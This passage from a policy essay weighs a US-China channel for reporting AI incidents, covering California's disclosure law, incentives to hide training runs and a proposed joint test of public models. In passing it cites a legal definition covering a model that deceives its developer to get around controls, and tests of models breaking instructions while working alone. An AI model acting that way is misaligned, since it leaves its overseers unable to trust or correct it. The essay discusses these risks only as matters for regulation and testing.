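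A Chinese analyst can learn from these reports which dangers a company tests for and roughly what it found in the models it sells. The analyst can learn little about M, because a developer doesn't have to publish a report on a model until it makes that model available to others, and M has never left the company. Developers may also remove trade secrets and anything that would harm national security.

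The law defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer. Some of the most capable models on sale may therefore fall outside this definition, though Anthropic publishes system cards anyway.

California's government receives more information from AI developers than Beijing does. Large developers must send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and the office keeps these confidential. Of the disclosures American law requires, a summary about M would come closest to the proposed package. A federal version of this requirement could give Washington the facts it would need for a disclosure to Beijing, but every office that holds such summaries is another target for spies.

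California's definition of a critical incident could also be a starting point for the channel with China, but it would need changes. It mostly depends on death, injury or a catastrophe, though it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to somebody being hurt. The July attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test environment, might not have counted. A government that suspects it is under attack would want to hear about such an event whether or not anyone was injured.

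The deadlines are also too long. California allows 15 days for most reports and 24 hours when there is an immediate danger to life. From January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours. Those periods suit a regulator investigating what went wrong, but if an American model were loose in a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might have to decide within hours whether to retaliate.

California could help the talks. Jerry McNerney, a state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that federal cooperation with China might move slowly and that California could go first, building trust and a framework that others could adopt. A state can't make a treaty with China or promise to reveal classified information, but California officials could compare notes with Chinese officials on how they handle incident reports, which might be less politically difficult than a meeting between U.S. and Chinese intelligence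 agencies.

### Who gains from telling

The country that is behind has more to learn from disclosure and less to hide. This may partly explain why Beijing was quicker than Washington to announce the dialogue in May. A Chinese official who learned how far ahead M was would learn something new about the frontier, while an American official who received the equivalent facts about Moonshot's best model would mostly learn how close China was.

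American testers also need less help from China. Many leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so anyone can test the models without asking, as British and American officials did with Kimi K3. Washington would gain little from Chinese scores on these models. The companies generally publish less about how they tested for dangerous abilities. China's regulators require public chatbots to register and pass a security assessment, but they publish only lists of approved services, not detailed results. Washington would gain more from the developers' own safety tests, information about unreleased models, and advance notice of releases, since nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

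According to an article in War on the Rocks, it makes sense for two countries to declare large training runs to each other in advance if both expect development to continue, neither thinks a small lead will turn into a lasting monopoly, and the harm from an emergency response by the other side would outweigh the benefit of hiding a run. The article warns, however, that a large enough lead might give the leading country a decisive and durable advantage.

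A simple calculation shows how hardening changes that choice. Suppose a hidden run gives the leader a chance *r* of a lasting advantage worth *V*, and that declaring the run would forfeit this chance. If the rival discovers the run, which happens with probability *d*, its emergency response costs the leader *C*. The leader does better to declare the run only when

*dC* > *rV*.

Let *V* be 100 and *C* be 5. If spies would find the run 80 percent of the time, hiding it is worthwhile once the chance of a lasting advantage is above 4 percent. If better security cuts the chance of discovery to 20 percent, that threshold falls to 1 percent. Securing the labs therefore makes official disclosure more necessary for China but less attractive to the United States, which is another reason for Washington to commit to disclosure early.

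The Trump administration's public position makes it unlikely that Washington will accept a duty to disclose facts to China, though it could still choose to share some. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Trump opposed global regulation of AI. Bessent said after the summit that keeping American labs ahead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

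Some former American officials defend the talks on different grounds. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said in July that talking to Chinese officials let the United States see where China was going with AI and what had succeeded or failed. Chow reports that Chu also said a country shut out of those discussions couldn't understand the other side's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This argument is persuasive to Americans, but Chinese officials can read it too, and if they think the Americans have come to look for weaknesses, they will send people who know very little.

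The chip controls give Beijing another reason for caution. Analysts quoted after Shenzhen in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the controls and an unfinished tariff deal among the threats to better relations. Caixin reported on 24 November that Washington had also put Megaspeed and other South-East Asian companies on an export blacklist. Chinese negotiators might reasonably ask why they should tell the US government how many chips their developers own when it is trying to reduce that number.

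China has let American inspectors examine private companies' records under pressure before. For years Beijing refused to let the American audit regulator, the PCAOB, inspect the firms that audited Chinese companies listed in New York, partly because the audit files might contain state secrets. Congress then threatened to remove the companies from American stock exchanges. In 2022 the two sides reached a deal, and more than 30 inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong. Audit files are much less sensitive than model weights, and the threat of losing access to American investors gave Washington unusual leverage. Still, the case suggests that Beijing may accept inspections it has long opposed if refusing would mean losing something it values.

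### A first exchange

The two governments could begin by sharing test results for models that are already public. This would go further than comparing testing practices but expose almost nothing that either side keeps secret. They would also learn whether they can trust each other's testers before discussing a model like M.

1. The governments choose three American and three Chinese models that are on sale or free to download.
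2. They agree on 200 short tasks in a subject close to the incident channel, such as whether a model stays within its instructions when it works alone.
3. Each side tests all six models in its own laboratory and gives the other a hash of its results, with a long random number added.
4. They reveal the results on the same day and discuss any large differences.

If American testers found that a Chinese model broke its instructions in 12 percent of tasks and Chinese testers reported 11 percent, each side would have some evidence that the other was competent and honest. If the Chinese figure were 2 percent, the experts would have to find out whether the testers had used different instructions or someone had hidden bad results. They could do so by rerunning the disputed tasks, because both sides would have the model. No such check exists for M, so it is better to learn to resolve disagreements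 using models that both sides can run.

Chinese testers would need permission to use the American models, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China. Washington would worry about distillation, but the tests would produce 30,000 answers (50 attempts at each of 200 tasks on three models), about 0.2% of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic complained about. The companies could provide a supervised account and close it afterwards.

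In return, Washington would probably want Chinese developers' own safety test results and a few weeks' notice before they release the weights of a much stronger model. It would also want a named Chinese office to answer the incident channel at any hour. Beijing would want lawful access to American models for its testers, a say in the definitions, and prompt warnings when American models attack Chinese networks. It would probably also ask for looser chip controls.

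Washington is unlikely to trade chips for test results. A deal for the chips it currently allows would also be strange, because Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200s they can already buy with a licence. Exchanging information for information would be easier, and either side could stop without disrupting the trade agreements.

Even this small exchange would require companies' help, and Fist and colleagues suggest industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum as a place to agree on what to share. The leaders' next chance to approve such an exchange is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 there, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They could ask their officials to complete one round of testing before the trade truce expires in January, but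 deciding who answers the incident channel would be more urgent.
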